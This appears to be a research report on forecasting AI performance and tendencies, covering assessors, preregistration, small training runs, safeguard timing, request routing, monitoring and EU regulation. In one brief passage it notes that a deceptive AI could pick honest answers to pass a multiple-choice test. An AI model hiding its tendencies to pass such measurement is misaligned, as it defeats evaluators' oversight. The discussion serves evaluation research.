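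An error of that size is too large for choosing a model. But GPT-5 did much better than chance at judging which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder. Those judgments could help designers decide where to spend their budget. Screening may work less well for new models, which lack the long published record that GPT-5 could draw on for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Researchers should train one assessor on the new questions and another on an equal number from existing benchmarks. If broader coverage helps assessors generalize, the first should lose less AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks, especially when predicting the success of reasoning models.

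### Tendencies as well as abilities

A system may be able to do a task and still fail because of how it tends to behave. Suppose an agent has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious agent takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both miss the best option.

More ability never hurts, but both too much caution and too little can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* therefore uses a hill-shaped curve for tendencies:

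P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the system's tendency on a scale from about −3 to +3, and l and u are the ends of the range in which it is likely to succeed. The slope a is larger for narrower ranges, and A scales the curve so that its maximum is 1. For the choice of bets, the range runs from −3 (reckless) to 1 (slightly cautious). With a basic slope of 1, an agent at −1 always chooses correctly, one at 1 chooses correctly 54% of the time, and one at 3 chooses correctly 4% of the time.

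The researchers added ratings for risk aversion, introversion and answering beyond one's knowledge to the 18 ADeLe demand levels. They trained assessors for 12 models on six existing benchmarks. On benchmarks left out of training, the extra ratings raised the assessors' AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On benchmarks included in training, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. These benchmarks mostly test reasoning and comprehension, so the gain might be larger for agents that have to decide when to act or ask for help.

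*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies, with 8,376 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote each question to fit a chosen range, and GPT-5.1 then rated the question's range without seeing the chosen one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Questions are easy to produce this way, but agreement between two models from the same company is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. The paper doesn't use the questions to measure any AI system.

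The scales for risk aversion and for answering beyond one's knowledge cover parts of what people mean by caution. None of the scales measures deception directly, though the Machiavellianism scale comes close. A multiple-choice test may be a poor way to measure deception, because a deceptive system could choose the honest answers. The best evidence for any of these scales would be that its scores predict behaviour in real work, such as how often an agent deletes files without asking.

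### Predictions registered before the tests

With more features and scales to choose from, researchers can more easily find a predictor that fits past results by luck. They can guard against this by registering their predictions and methods before the results exist. OpenAI did so for part of its GPT-4 forecast, but the practice is unusual. *Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI research venues don't require it, and Reuel and colleagues found no benchmark record that linked to a registered plan. Researchers in other fields report that registration makes projects longer and more stressful, but on the whole they recommend it.

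*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how registration can work when new models appear every few weeks. The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models, then registered the full protocol on 25 March 2026, with rules for which future models would qualify. They then applied it to the six eligible models released afterwards, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Registering beforehand meant they couldn't adjust the method to suit these models' results.

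A contest for predictors could use the same principle with secret tasks. Each entrant would submit a program that estimates an AI system's chance of success on any question. After the deadline, the organisers would run the systems on new benchmarks and score the estimates. Entries should have to beat both a forecast based on the system's average score and one based on a single difficulty rating, since the difficulty-based forecast came close to ADeLe for reasoning models.

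With a thousand questions, half of them answered correctly, organisers could measure an AUROC of 0.75 to within about 0.03. But if all the questions came from one benchmark, the result would be weak evidence of how well a predictor works on others. Organisers should therefore spend their money on more benchmarks before more questions. People could enter too. In a small pilot by Park and colleagues, seven PhD students predicted benchmark scores with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the mean. If the same predictors do well in several rounds, users will have a reason to trust them on untested tasks.

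### Training systems to be easier to predict

Developers could also change the AI system so that its failures are easier to foresee. Zhou, Casares and colleagues describe two proposals from the 2024 study of how language models' errors relate to human judgements of difficulty. One is to penalise errors on easy tasks more heavily during training. The other is to teach models to abstain from tasks beyond their ability. The paper reports no experiment on either, so we don't know how much they would reduce performance.

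The first proposal could be worth a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 50 of 100 hard ones. Penalizing easy errors more heavily might raise its score on easy questions to 98 and lower its score on hard ones to 40. Accuracy would fall from 70% to 69%, but the AUROC of a forecaster who knew only which questions were easy would rise from 0.74 to 0.84. If she used the model only on easy questions, its error rate would be 2% instead of 10%.

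Abstaining has a more direct drawback, which is the loss of correct answers. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%, so it withholds even answers that are 70% likely to be right. The rule also works only if the model estimates its chances accurately, which current models often fail to do.

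An experiment in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* suggests that caution doesn't reliably make a model more predictable. The researchers used prompts rather than training to make models more or less willing to answer. Each of the 360 questions came with a passage, and half the questions couldn't be answered from their passages. The table shows the AUROC of assessors that used the 18 demand levels.

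| Model | Prompted to hold back | Neutral prompt | Prompted to answer regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.654 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning version) | 0.576 | 0.740 | 0.725 |
| Average of all models tested | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.670 |

GPT-4o became much easier to predict when told to hold back from answering, but Qwen became harder to predict. Even GPT-4o may not have improved. A model that declined every question would be useless, but an assessor could predict it well because it would be right on all the unanswerable questions and wrong on all the others.

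The closest evidence from training is Hathidara's experiment, in which a small agent learned to state its confidence more accurately without getting worse at its tasks. A fuller test would train two copies of a model, one with the new penalties and one without, and compare them on unseen questions. The penalties work if users, relying on a predictor chosen in advance, can accept more answers from the copy trained with them than from the other copy at the same error rate.

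### When published questions leak into training data

Publishing questions along with their results makes it easier for developers to train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. If memorised answers inflate the scores, an assessor trained on those scores will overestimate performance on new questions of the same difficulty, and adding more records of the same kind won't correct the error.

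Leaks can also make a language model look like a better predictor than it is, if its training data included the results. Park and colleagues reduced this risk by removing benchmark names from their descriptions and using papers published after the model's training data ended. GPT-5's average error was 14.7 points on established data sets and 15.1 on new ones, so memorized results probably explain little of its success.

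Designers can keep questions secret until they have tested the current models, then publish them. The results for those models stay sound, but the next generation of models needs new questions, which are expensive when experts have to write them. Designers can also publish each question's demand levels and outcomes without its text, since ADeLe's random forest uses only the levels and outcomes.

Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones, as OpenAI did in SWE-bench Verified, and from rating old ones on new scales. An independent group with access to the questions could do some of this work. The questions don't stay fully secret anyway, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending them to that developer. The risk of leaks is a good reason to delay or restrict access to the questions, but not to withhold the record of which ones a model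 got right.

### Which steps should come first

Developers can start by saving their settings and per-question results, since nobody can recover these later without rerunning the tests. They should also begin repeated trials at this stage. The trials need only a sample of questions, and they show which benchmarks are worth building a better predictor for.

New test sets and prediction contests are best developed together, because the same questions can serve as a contest's secret tasks and then join the shared records when it ends. Contests can start with abilities alone, before scales of tendencies are ready, and later rounds can test whether adding a scale for caution improves the forecasts.

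Large-scale training for predictability should wait until some predictors have done well in several contests. A developer who trains a system to suit a weak predictor may end up with a system whose failures only that predictor can foresee. Small experiments with abstention can start sooner, because developers don't need an outside predictor to count the wrong answers avoided and the right answers lost.

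## What developers and deployers could do with reliable predictions

Developers have to choose training data and prepare safeguards before they can test the finished model. Companies that use the model have to decide which requests to give it before they know which answers will be right. Better forecasts would improve these decisions, but a company needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking of requests, because a predictor that ranks well but is badly calibrated can leave it worse off than having no predictor.

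### Choosing training data with small runs

A developer with 25 candidate collections of training text can't afford to train a large model on each. The usual solution is to train a small model on each collection, then train the large model on the collection that gave the best results. The developer only needs to predict which collection will produce a better large model, not what that model will score.

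In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models correctly predict which of two training datasets will produce the better large model. They trained 1,050 models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 datasets. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether results from the small models correctly predicted which one produced the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They call the share of correct predictions decision accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

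Comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the right choice in about 80% of pairs. Each of these runs took roughly 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 collections took about half the compute of training a single billion-parameter model.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes of model. In principle, a fitted curve can show that one collection will overtake another at a larger size, which a ranking at one size can't. But none of the eight methods led to better decisions than the simple ranking for the same compute.

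Some wrong picks are unavoidable because chance affects the large models too. When the researchers retrained a billion-parameter model on the same data with different random seeds, its accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that rankings are more likely to change with model size when scores are close or the benchmark is noisy. If so, many wrong picks are between data collections of nearly equal quality and do little harm. Decision accuracy doesn't capture this difference because it counts every pair equally.

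The choice of measure also matters. On two coding benchmarks, small models almost never produced a correct program, so their scores were useless for choosing data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the small models gave to the correct program, decision accuracy rose to about 80%. The same change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also warns that very small runs tend to be inaccurate guides for mathematics and code.

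Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended this idea to full written solutions. They fed the small model a solution written by a stronger model and checked how often the next token was among the five that the small model rated most probable. A model that can't solve a problem may still follow a solution. With models of 4 million parameters, this measure picked the better collection in over 85% of pairs. Ranking by the small models' own benchmark scores took about 10,000 times more compute to match that accuracy.

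The 85% may be an overestimate, because Patel and colleagues tried 80 measures on the same 25 collections and reported the best one. They also haven't shown that the method can choose data for hard reasoning tasks.

### When the small winner loses at full size

Training settings can change which data collection produces the better model. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a collection of web text called DCLM with a version that removes repeated text more strictly. DCLM produced the better small model at one learning rate, but the stricter version did when the rate was slightly higher.

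Comparisons such as DataDecide are limited because they use the same training settings for every data collection, while developers normally tune the settings to their chosen data before a large run. Wang and colleagues tuned their large models separately for each of 23 collections. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, their ranking of the collections had a correlation below 0.75 with the large models' ranking. Lower learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three types of small model tested. The researchers recommend training small models at rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

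To explain the reversals, they approximate the reduction in loss from one training step as aη − bη², where η is the learning rate. Suppose a = 2 and b = 3 for collection A, and a = 1.5 and b = 1 for collection B. Collection A reduces the loss more at a learning rate of 0.1 (0.17 against 0.14 for B), but less at a rate of 0.4 (0.32 against 0.44).

The formula doesn't show that the ranking at a low rate is the right one. In this example, A wins at low rates, but B is better when each collection uses its own best rate (0.56 against 0.33). The case for low rates therefore depends on the experiments and on a proof for a simpler kind of model. The largest models in the experiments had about a billion parameters, so we don't know whether the remedy works for much larger ones.

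Developers also use small runs to choose a model's design and training method, with similar risks. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that tuned image classifiers, including choosing whether to use mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Mixup made results 0.68 percentage points worse for a model with 5.8 million parameters and 10 image categories, but 0.77 points better for one with 22 million parameters and 100 categories. The agent kept its old settings until a person told it to recheck them. Since both the model and the task changed, we can't tell which caused the reversal.

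Developers can reduce these errors by trying more settings at each size. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, the expected error from an imperfect choice of settings shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random trials and γ is the effective number of settings to tune. Ten times more trials reduce the error tenfold with two settings, but only about threefold with four. The paper uses this relation to divide a fixed budget between sizes. Runs at the smallest size use so little of the budget that a developer can do many and still have most of it left for larger ones.

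### Preparing safeguards before a model is finished

Forecasts of dangerous abilities could help developers prepare safeguards in time. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks and developing biological weapons. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. If a model reached Critical during training, developers who tested only the finished model would find out too late to safeguard that training run.

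Even for the High level, starting early can save time. Suppose a developer needs four months to build the safeguards. If it waits for the final tests and they show that the model has reached High, the delay costs $90 million. If it starts before training and the model stays below High, it has wasted $10 million. Starting early is worthwhile when the chance p of reaching High satisfies:

p × 90 > (1 − p) × 10

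Starting early has a lower expected cost than waiting at any chance above 10%. At a forecast of 30%, the expected cost is $27 million for waiting and $7 million for starting early. These figures count only the developer's own money. Including the harm that an unprotected model could do to others would lower the threshold.

A low forecast probability that a model will reach a dangerous-capability threshold is not a good reason to skip testing for it. If forecasts of 5% are well calibrated, one in twenty models with that forecast will still reach that threshold. Forecasts of dangerous abilities may also be less accurate than forecasts of ordinary ones, because early models often score zero on the hardest tasks, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

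Patel and colleagues' method might provide an earlier signal, since it can detect progress before a model completes any task. They tested it on a single training run of the model OLMo-3-7B, using results up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. However, the method was the most accurate of the three on only five benchmarks, and all ten were multiple-choice. Many dangerous tasks require an agent to take a series of actions, but the researchers haven't tested the method on agents. Developers would also need expert solutions to the dangerous tasks, and keeping those solutions would be hazardous.

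### Refusing requests and handing them to people

A company that deploys an AI system can use predictions about individual requests. Prunty and colleagues point out that a company that can't predict failures has to either review every answer, which removes much of the saving, or accept a risk it doesn't understand. With a reliable predictor, the company can give the system the requests it will probably handle well and send the doubtful ones to people. If nobody is available, the company can refuse the doubtful requests, which keeps the system within its validity envelope.

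Suppose a person can answer a company's requests correctly for $4 each. An AI system costs almost nothing to run, but each wrong answer costs the company $20. If the AI has probability p of answering a request correctly, its expected cost is about (1 − p) × $20. This is less than $4 when p is above 80%, so the company should use the AI for those requests.

The company considers three predictors. Each costs 20 cents per request, and all three rank the requests identically, so they have the same AUROC. They differ only in their probabilities:

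| Type of request | Number | True success rate | Calibrated forecast | Overconfident forecast | Underconfident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 95% | 95% | 99% | 75% |
| Middling | 300 | 70% | 70% | 92% | 50% |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 30% | 85% | 20% |

Applying the 80% threshold to each set of forecasts gives these daily costs:

| Policy | Requests sent to people | Wrong answers from the AI | Total cost |
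|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers everything, no predictor | 0 | 190 | $3,800 |
| People answer everything, no predictor | 1,000 | 0 | $4,000 |
| Calibrated predictor | 400 | 30 | $2,400 |
| Overconfident predictor | 0 | 190 | $4,000 |
| Underconfident predictor | 1,000 | 0 | $4,200 |

The calibrated predictor saves $1,400 a day compared with letting the AI answer everything. The other two cost more than having no predictor, because the company pays for forecasts that all fall on the same side of the threshold and so never change its decision.

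The company can fix this by recalibrating the forecasts on a sample of graded requests. When staff capacity is fixed, the forecasts only need to rank the requests correctly. If staff can handle 200 requests a day, for example, the company can send them the 200 with the lowest forecasts. With any of the three predictors, these would be all 100 hard requests and 100 middling ones, for a total cost of $2,800. The company still needs accurate probabilities to decide how many requests staff should handle.

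The threshold also depends on how accurate people are. If they get 5% of answers wrong, a request sent to a person costs $5 on average, and the AI is cheaper when its success rate is above 75%.

### Routing requests to the cheapest adequate model

A company with several models can route each request to the one with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = c + (1 − p) × L

Here c is the price of running the model, p is its predicted chance of success on this request, and L is the cost of a failure. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per request and a large one costs 20 cents.

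| Request | Cost of a failure | Small model's chance of success | Large model's chance of success | Expected cost, small | Expected cost, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question | $2 | 95% | 98% | $0.11 | $0.24 |
| Difficult question | $2 | 60% | 90% | $0.81 | $0.40 |
| Routine question with more at stake | $50 | 95% | 98% | $2.51 | $1.20 |

The small model is adequate for the routine question when a mistake costs $2, but not when it costs $50. A router based only on the question's difficulty would pick the wrong model in one of these cases.

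The predictor also has to be cheap. In this example, routing can save at most 19 cents in running costs per request, so a predictor that costs 20 cents per request can pay for itself only by preventing failures. This could be a problem for ADeLe, given the cost of its ratings.

If a company routes each request to the model with the highest forecast chance of success, that forecast will be too high on average, as happens when users reword a request until its forecast looks good. Suppose ten models each have an 80% chance of success on a request, and each forecast has an independent random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of the ten forecasts will average about 88%. The company should therefore check calibration on the requests it routes to each model.

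### Choosing which work to give to AI

Before a company can route requests, it has to decide which kinds of work are worth trying with AI. Prunty and colleagues developed a method to help with this decision. They profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI and asked 410 employees in six occupational domains, from warehouse work to client care, what their jobs require.

The researchers adapted the ADeLe method to profile the systems. Two language models rated the demands of about 19,500 test questions, and a statistical model used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate eight capabilities, including language, social cognition and action planning. All six systems were strong in language and factual knowledge, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects.

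Each employee picked the five most important of 18 work activities. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. Their answers were similar across activities, with planning, memory and language near the top for almost every activity.

A system's suitability score for an activity is an average of its capabilities, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on all 18 activities. The ranking of the systems changed little from one activity to the next, so for most activities the scores mainly show which system is strongest overall.

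The scores weight each capability by its importance to the work but don't account for the level the work requires. Suppose an activity is weighted 80% on language and 20% on planning, and requires at least level 3 in both. On the study's logarithmic scale, a system with 4 in language and 2 in planning scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, while a system with 3.5 in both scores 3.5. The first system ranks higher, but only the second could do the activity, because the first falls short in planning. Prunty and colleagues state that their scores don't test whether a system meets such thresholds and aren't probabilities of success.

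The analysis applied the method to one company, using answers from 35 of its employees, and identified communicating and researching as the clearest opportunities for AI. It labels an activity as suitable if its score is above the median for the company's activities, so some activities will look promising even if AI can't do any of them well.

The researchers checked their statistical method on simulated systems with known capability profiles, and it recovered those profiles well. But they used the same assumptions to create the simulated answers and to analyse them, and they didn't compare the scores with results from real work. They also tested the models without the tools and external memory that companies often add.

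Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot. The pilot would then show whether the system can do the work, and the graded cases could be used to train a predictor of its performance on individual requests.

### Monitoring each domain after release

A good pilot doesn't guarantee good results later, because users and models change. A company therefore needs to track success separately for each domain, such as refunds, deliveries and complaints. People have to grade many of the answers, and some domains may have only a few graded cases. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) offers a method for evaluating domains in this situation.

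The company grades a random sample from each domain and has a language model judge every case, including those that nobody graded. Suppose people find that 74% of the graded refund cases succeeded, while the automatic judge gives those same cases an average of 84%. The judge's average for all refund cases is 80%. The adjusted estimate is:

0.74 + λ × (0.80 − 0.84)

The factor λ reflects how well the judge's scores predict human grades, and the method estimates it from the sample. If λ is 1, the estimate is 70%. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate stays near 74%.

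The next step, smoothing, borrows strength from other domains. A statistical model uses all the domains to work out what success rate to expect in this one, for example from the judge's average score for it. The final estimate is a compromise:

final estimate = γ × (domain's own estimate) + (1 − γ) × (expected rate)

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the variance of the domain's own estimate, which is large when there are few graded cases, and σ² measures how much domains typically differ from their expected rates. Suppose two domains each have an estimate of 60% and an expected rate of 80%, and σ is 0.05. The first has few graded cases and a standard error of 0.10, so γ is 0.2 and the final estimate is 76%. The second has many graded cases and a standard error of 0.02, so γ is 0.86 and the final estimate is 63%.

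Kawano and colleagues tested the method on data with known outcomes for every case. One test used 68,371 responses from 21 language models. Users had rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 100. The researchers divided the responses into 63 domains by model and type of conversation, then used only a tenth of the ratings. The typical error fell from 2.5 points with simple averages to 1.5 with the best version of the method. In the quarter of domains with the least precise estimates, the 95% intervals narrowed from 15 points to 7.

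Smoothing alone contributed little in the other test, on a model's accuracy in 34 types of task. Most of the improvement came from extra information about each domain, such as how earlier models had done on the same questions. A company without useful information of this kind should expect a smaller benefit.

The graded cases have to come from a probability sample, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Companies often grade the conversations that users complain about, which makes the system look worse than it is. Kawano and colleagues simulated a milder version of this bias by selecting user-rejected responses about twice as often as others. Grading more cases left the bias in place and narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so they contained the true value less often.

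Smoothing may also delay the discovery of a new problem. If a software update really reduces success in a small domain to 60%, the estimate of 76% in the example hides most of the fall. Kawano and colleagues studied fixed sets of past cases, so their tests don't show how quickly the method detects a change. A company can also check the unsmoothed estimate and grade more cases wherever the two differ widely.

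### When people rely too much on the forecasts

A forecast can change how carefully people check an answer. Suppose reviewers check all 1,000 AI answers in the earlier example and catch 80% of the 190 mistakes, leaving 38. The company then shows them a calibrated forecast for each answer. They skim the 600 easy cases and catch only 20% of the 30 mistakes there, but they check the other 400 closely and catch 90% of the 160 mistakes. That leaves 40 mistakes, about as many as before, and the reviewers probably save time.

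With the overconfident predictor, every forecast is at least 85%. If the reviewers skim all the answers as a result, they miss 152 mistakes and do much worse than they would have without any forecasts.

The company can detect this by having some reviewers judge a random sample of answers without seeing the forecasts. The sample should include answers with high forecasts, because reviewers are most likely to skim those. The company can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before showing them the forecast.

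### When some groups get refused more often

A predictor can be well calibrated overall and still lead a company to treat a small group unfairly. Suppose the AI succeeds on 85% of requests from both native speakers and second-language writers. The predictor was trained mostly on native speakers' requests, and it forecasts 85% for all of those but only 75% for all requests from second-language writers. If the company refuses requests with forecasts below 80%, it refuses every request from second-language writers and none from native speakers. If second-language writers send a tenth of the requests, the average calibration gap is only 0.1 × 10 = 1 percentage point. The company has to measure calibration separately for each group to find the problem.

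Tests with simulated users may not reveal it, because simulations can match some groups less well than others, as Caban's figures for two varieties of English suggest. A predictor trained on such simulations could be less accurate for the groups they match less well.

If the AI really does succeed on only 75% of second-language requests, the forecasts are correct. Refusing the requests protects these users from more frequent mistakes, but it also denies them a service that others get. Lowering the threshold for these users would give them access, but the AI would fail on 25% of their requests, compared with 15% for native speakers. The company can't equalise both access and failure rates by changing the threshold alone. It could send these requests to people while it improves the system for this group, provided the wait isn't much longer.

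Smoothing can make such differences harder to see, because it pulls the estimate for a small group towards the value the model predicts from the other groups. The company can counter this by grading a larger share of the small group's cases. If it records each case's chance of selection, it can weight the results accordingly and still estimate the success rate for all users.

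## What regulators could do with reliable predictions

European Union law already requires developers of some AI systems to state what accuracy users can expect. If regulators could rely on more detailed forecasts, they could approve a system only for the conditions in which it works, check developers' claims against results, and require safeguards before a dangerous model exists. But better forecasts could make developers liable for more of the harm their systems cause, which may discourage some developers from making forecasts.

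### What EU law requires now

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. It gives no figures, but directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy that "can be expected" and any foreseeable circumstances that may change it. Article 9 requires developers to test a system before selling it, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined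 beforehand.

Together, these duties come close to requiring a validity envelope. But a developer could plausibly meet them by giving an average accuracy and a warning, such as "90% accurate; blurred images may reduce accuracy". A hospital with many blurred images would need to know how much blurring reduces accuracy.

Among general-purpose models, the extra duties apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, a threshold now under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The threshold is a simple predictor that uses compute as a proxy for dangerous abilities. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model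 misbehave.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Article 55 of the Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but grants a presumption of conformity only to those who follow a European harmonised standard. By its own terms, the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further than the Act when it writes that signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity".

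The Code also covers the quality of the tests. A sample safety framework that METR (2025) based partly on the Code calls for internal validity (results that don't come from a fault in the test), external validity, reproducibility and safety margins. Developers also have to draw out a model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises this requirement as matching the elicitation to both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. For example, an evaluator who allows only one attempt at each task may greatly underestimate what an attacker could do with several.

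A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

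### Approval for stated conditions of use

Suppose a system finds 95% of fractures on X-rays from fixed machines and 70% on those from portable ones. If 80% of the test images come from fixed machines, it averages 90%. If only half do, it averages 82.5%. A regulator that requires an average of 90% would approve the system after the first test and reject it after the second. In either case, the system would find 70% of fractures at a field hospital that has only portable machines.

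The regulator could instead approve the system for fixed machines only. Zhou, Casares and colleagues describe deploying systems only under conditions where they are predictably safe as a key principle of safety. The required level should apply to each condition separately. Otherwise a developer could include some portable machines in the approval and offset the poorer results on them with good results on fixed ones, which the definition of the validity envelope allows.

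A regulator approving a system for two tested conditions can read both success rates from a table, but a predictor helps when there are too many conditions to test. Suppose ten factors affect accuracy, such as the type of machine, the patient's age group and whether there is a plaster cast, and each has two possible values. That makes 1,024 combinations, and testing 200 images of each would take 204,800 images. A developer could instead test 100 combinations, train a predictor on 80 of them and check its forecasts on the other 20. If those forecasts are accurate, the regulator has some reason to approve untested combinations as well. The reason is weaker for hospitals unlike those in the test, since they may differ in a way that nobody recorded.

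Users also have to be able to tell whether a case meets the conditions of an approval. A hospital knows which machine took an X-ray but not whether a fracture is unusual, so it would struggle to comply with an approval that excludes unusual fractures. Sometimes the condition has to be a procedure for users to carry out. The alert threshold that suited Epic's sepsis model at one hospital would have missed more patients at another, so a regulator could approve such a model on condition that each hospital sets the threshold using its own records.

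Software updates are another difficulty, because an approval of the old version may not fit the new one. Article 13 already provides for changes to a system and its performance that the developer determined in advance, at the first assessment. With a reliable predictor, a developer could forecast how a planned update would change the success rate in each condition. The regulator could let the update go ahead and require a new assessment only if the results fell outside the forecast range.

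Conditional approval suits systems with a specific purpose. A general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for anyone to list the conditions, so regulators would have to approve the products that companies build with it, or rely on a predictor that assesses each request.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Regulators can learn whether to trust a developer's forecasts by comparing earlier ones with what happened. Suppose a developer gives each of 10,000 requests one of three forecasts, and an auditor later grades the answers:

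| Forecast chance of success | Requests | Expected failures | Range chance would usually produce | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,000 | 60 | 45 to 75 | 66 |
| 95% | 3,000 | 150 | 127 to 173 | 240 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 200 | 175 to 225 | 190 |

The first and third groups are consistent with the forecasts. The middle group has 90 more failures than expected, far more than chance would explain, so the auditor should ask what those requests have in common.

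Checking only calibration would be a mistake. A developer that forecast a 95% chance of success for every request would have expected 500 failures, and there were 496, so its forecasts would look almost perfectly calibrated. The more detailed forecasts have a better Brier score, 0.044 against 0.047, where lower is better. The Brier score also penalises excessive caution. If regulators penalised only overly optimistic forecasts, a developer could avoid every penalty by forecasting failure for every request.

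Article 72 provides part of what such an audit needs, because it requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. It doesn't mention recording forecasts beforehand, and without that record a developer can claim afterwards that it expected whichever failures occurred. The Commission has to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Adding a section for dated forecasts to the template would take little work, and auditors could then score the forecasts.

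The auditor should choose which cases to grade, because a developer could leave out the embarrassing ones. As in a company's own monitoring, the sample should be random and include some requests that the predictor would have rejected.

### Earlier triggers for safeguards

If a regulator waits for a finished model to show a dangerous ability, the safeguards may not be ready. The Code therefore requires some forecasting. Developers who sign it divide each systemic risk into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. They may use forecasts produced jointly with other developers.

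Regulators could use these estimates to decide when a developer must start work on safeguards. Suppose a developer puts the chance of reaching the next tier at 10% within three months, 30% within six and 60% within a year, and the safeguards take six months to build. If work must start once the chance of reaching the tier before the safeguards are ready exceeds 20%, the developer has to start now. If the same threshold applied only to the next three months, the developer could wait, and could then spend several months at the new tier without adequate protection.

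The Code's section on timelines sets no such probability. The wide range of two-year projections for METR's time horizon suggests that current forecasts may be too rough to support a strict one. The Code's second safeguard against bad forecasts is to run lighter tests at set points, such as whenever training compute or user access reaches a certain level. If a model improves faster than expected, these tests can reveal it before training ends.

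Auditors would have few timeline forecasts to score, since five developers with four risks each would produce only 20 a year. Suppose each forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching a new tier, and developers reached one in six cases instead of the expected two. If the forecasts were accurate and the outcomes independent, a result at least that high would occur only about 1% of the time. But one advance in training methods could push all five developers into a new tier in the same year, so the six cases might have a single cause.

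### How better predictors could widen a legal duty

Zhou, Casares and colleagues link prediction to liability. Stated in full, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. A company has a duty to take reasonable precautions against harm it could have foreseen.
2. It could have foreseen a harm if an available method would have predicted it.
3. Better predictors can predict harms that no earlier method could.
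4. For some of these harms there is a reasonable precaution, such as refusing the request or asking a person to check the answer.
5. Therefore, better predictors widen the company's duty.

The first step describes negligence, which many legal systems recognise. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm whether or not it could have foreseen it, so better predictors can help it avoid harm but don't change what it owes for harm that occurs.

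The second step is the most open to dispute. Courts could ask what the company predicted, what a careful company would have predicted, or what anyone could have predicted with any method. Zhou, Casares and colleagues seem to favour something close to the last, since they refer to "any available and conceivable diligent method" and say that the system's designers needn't have predicted the harm themselves. But "available" and "conceivable" can lead to different verdicts. A researcher can conceive of an assessor trained on a developer's private records, but a small company that rents the model can't build one, so it would be unreasonable to hold that company responsible for not using it.

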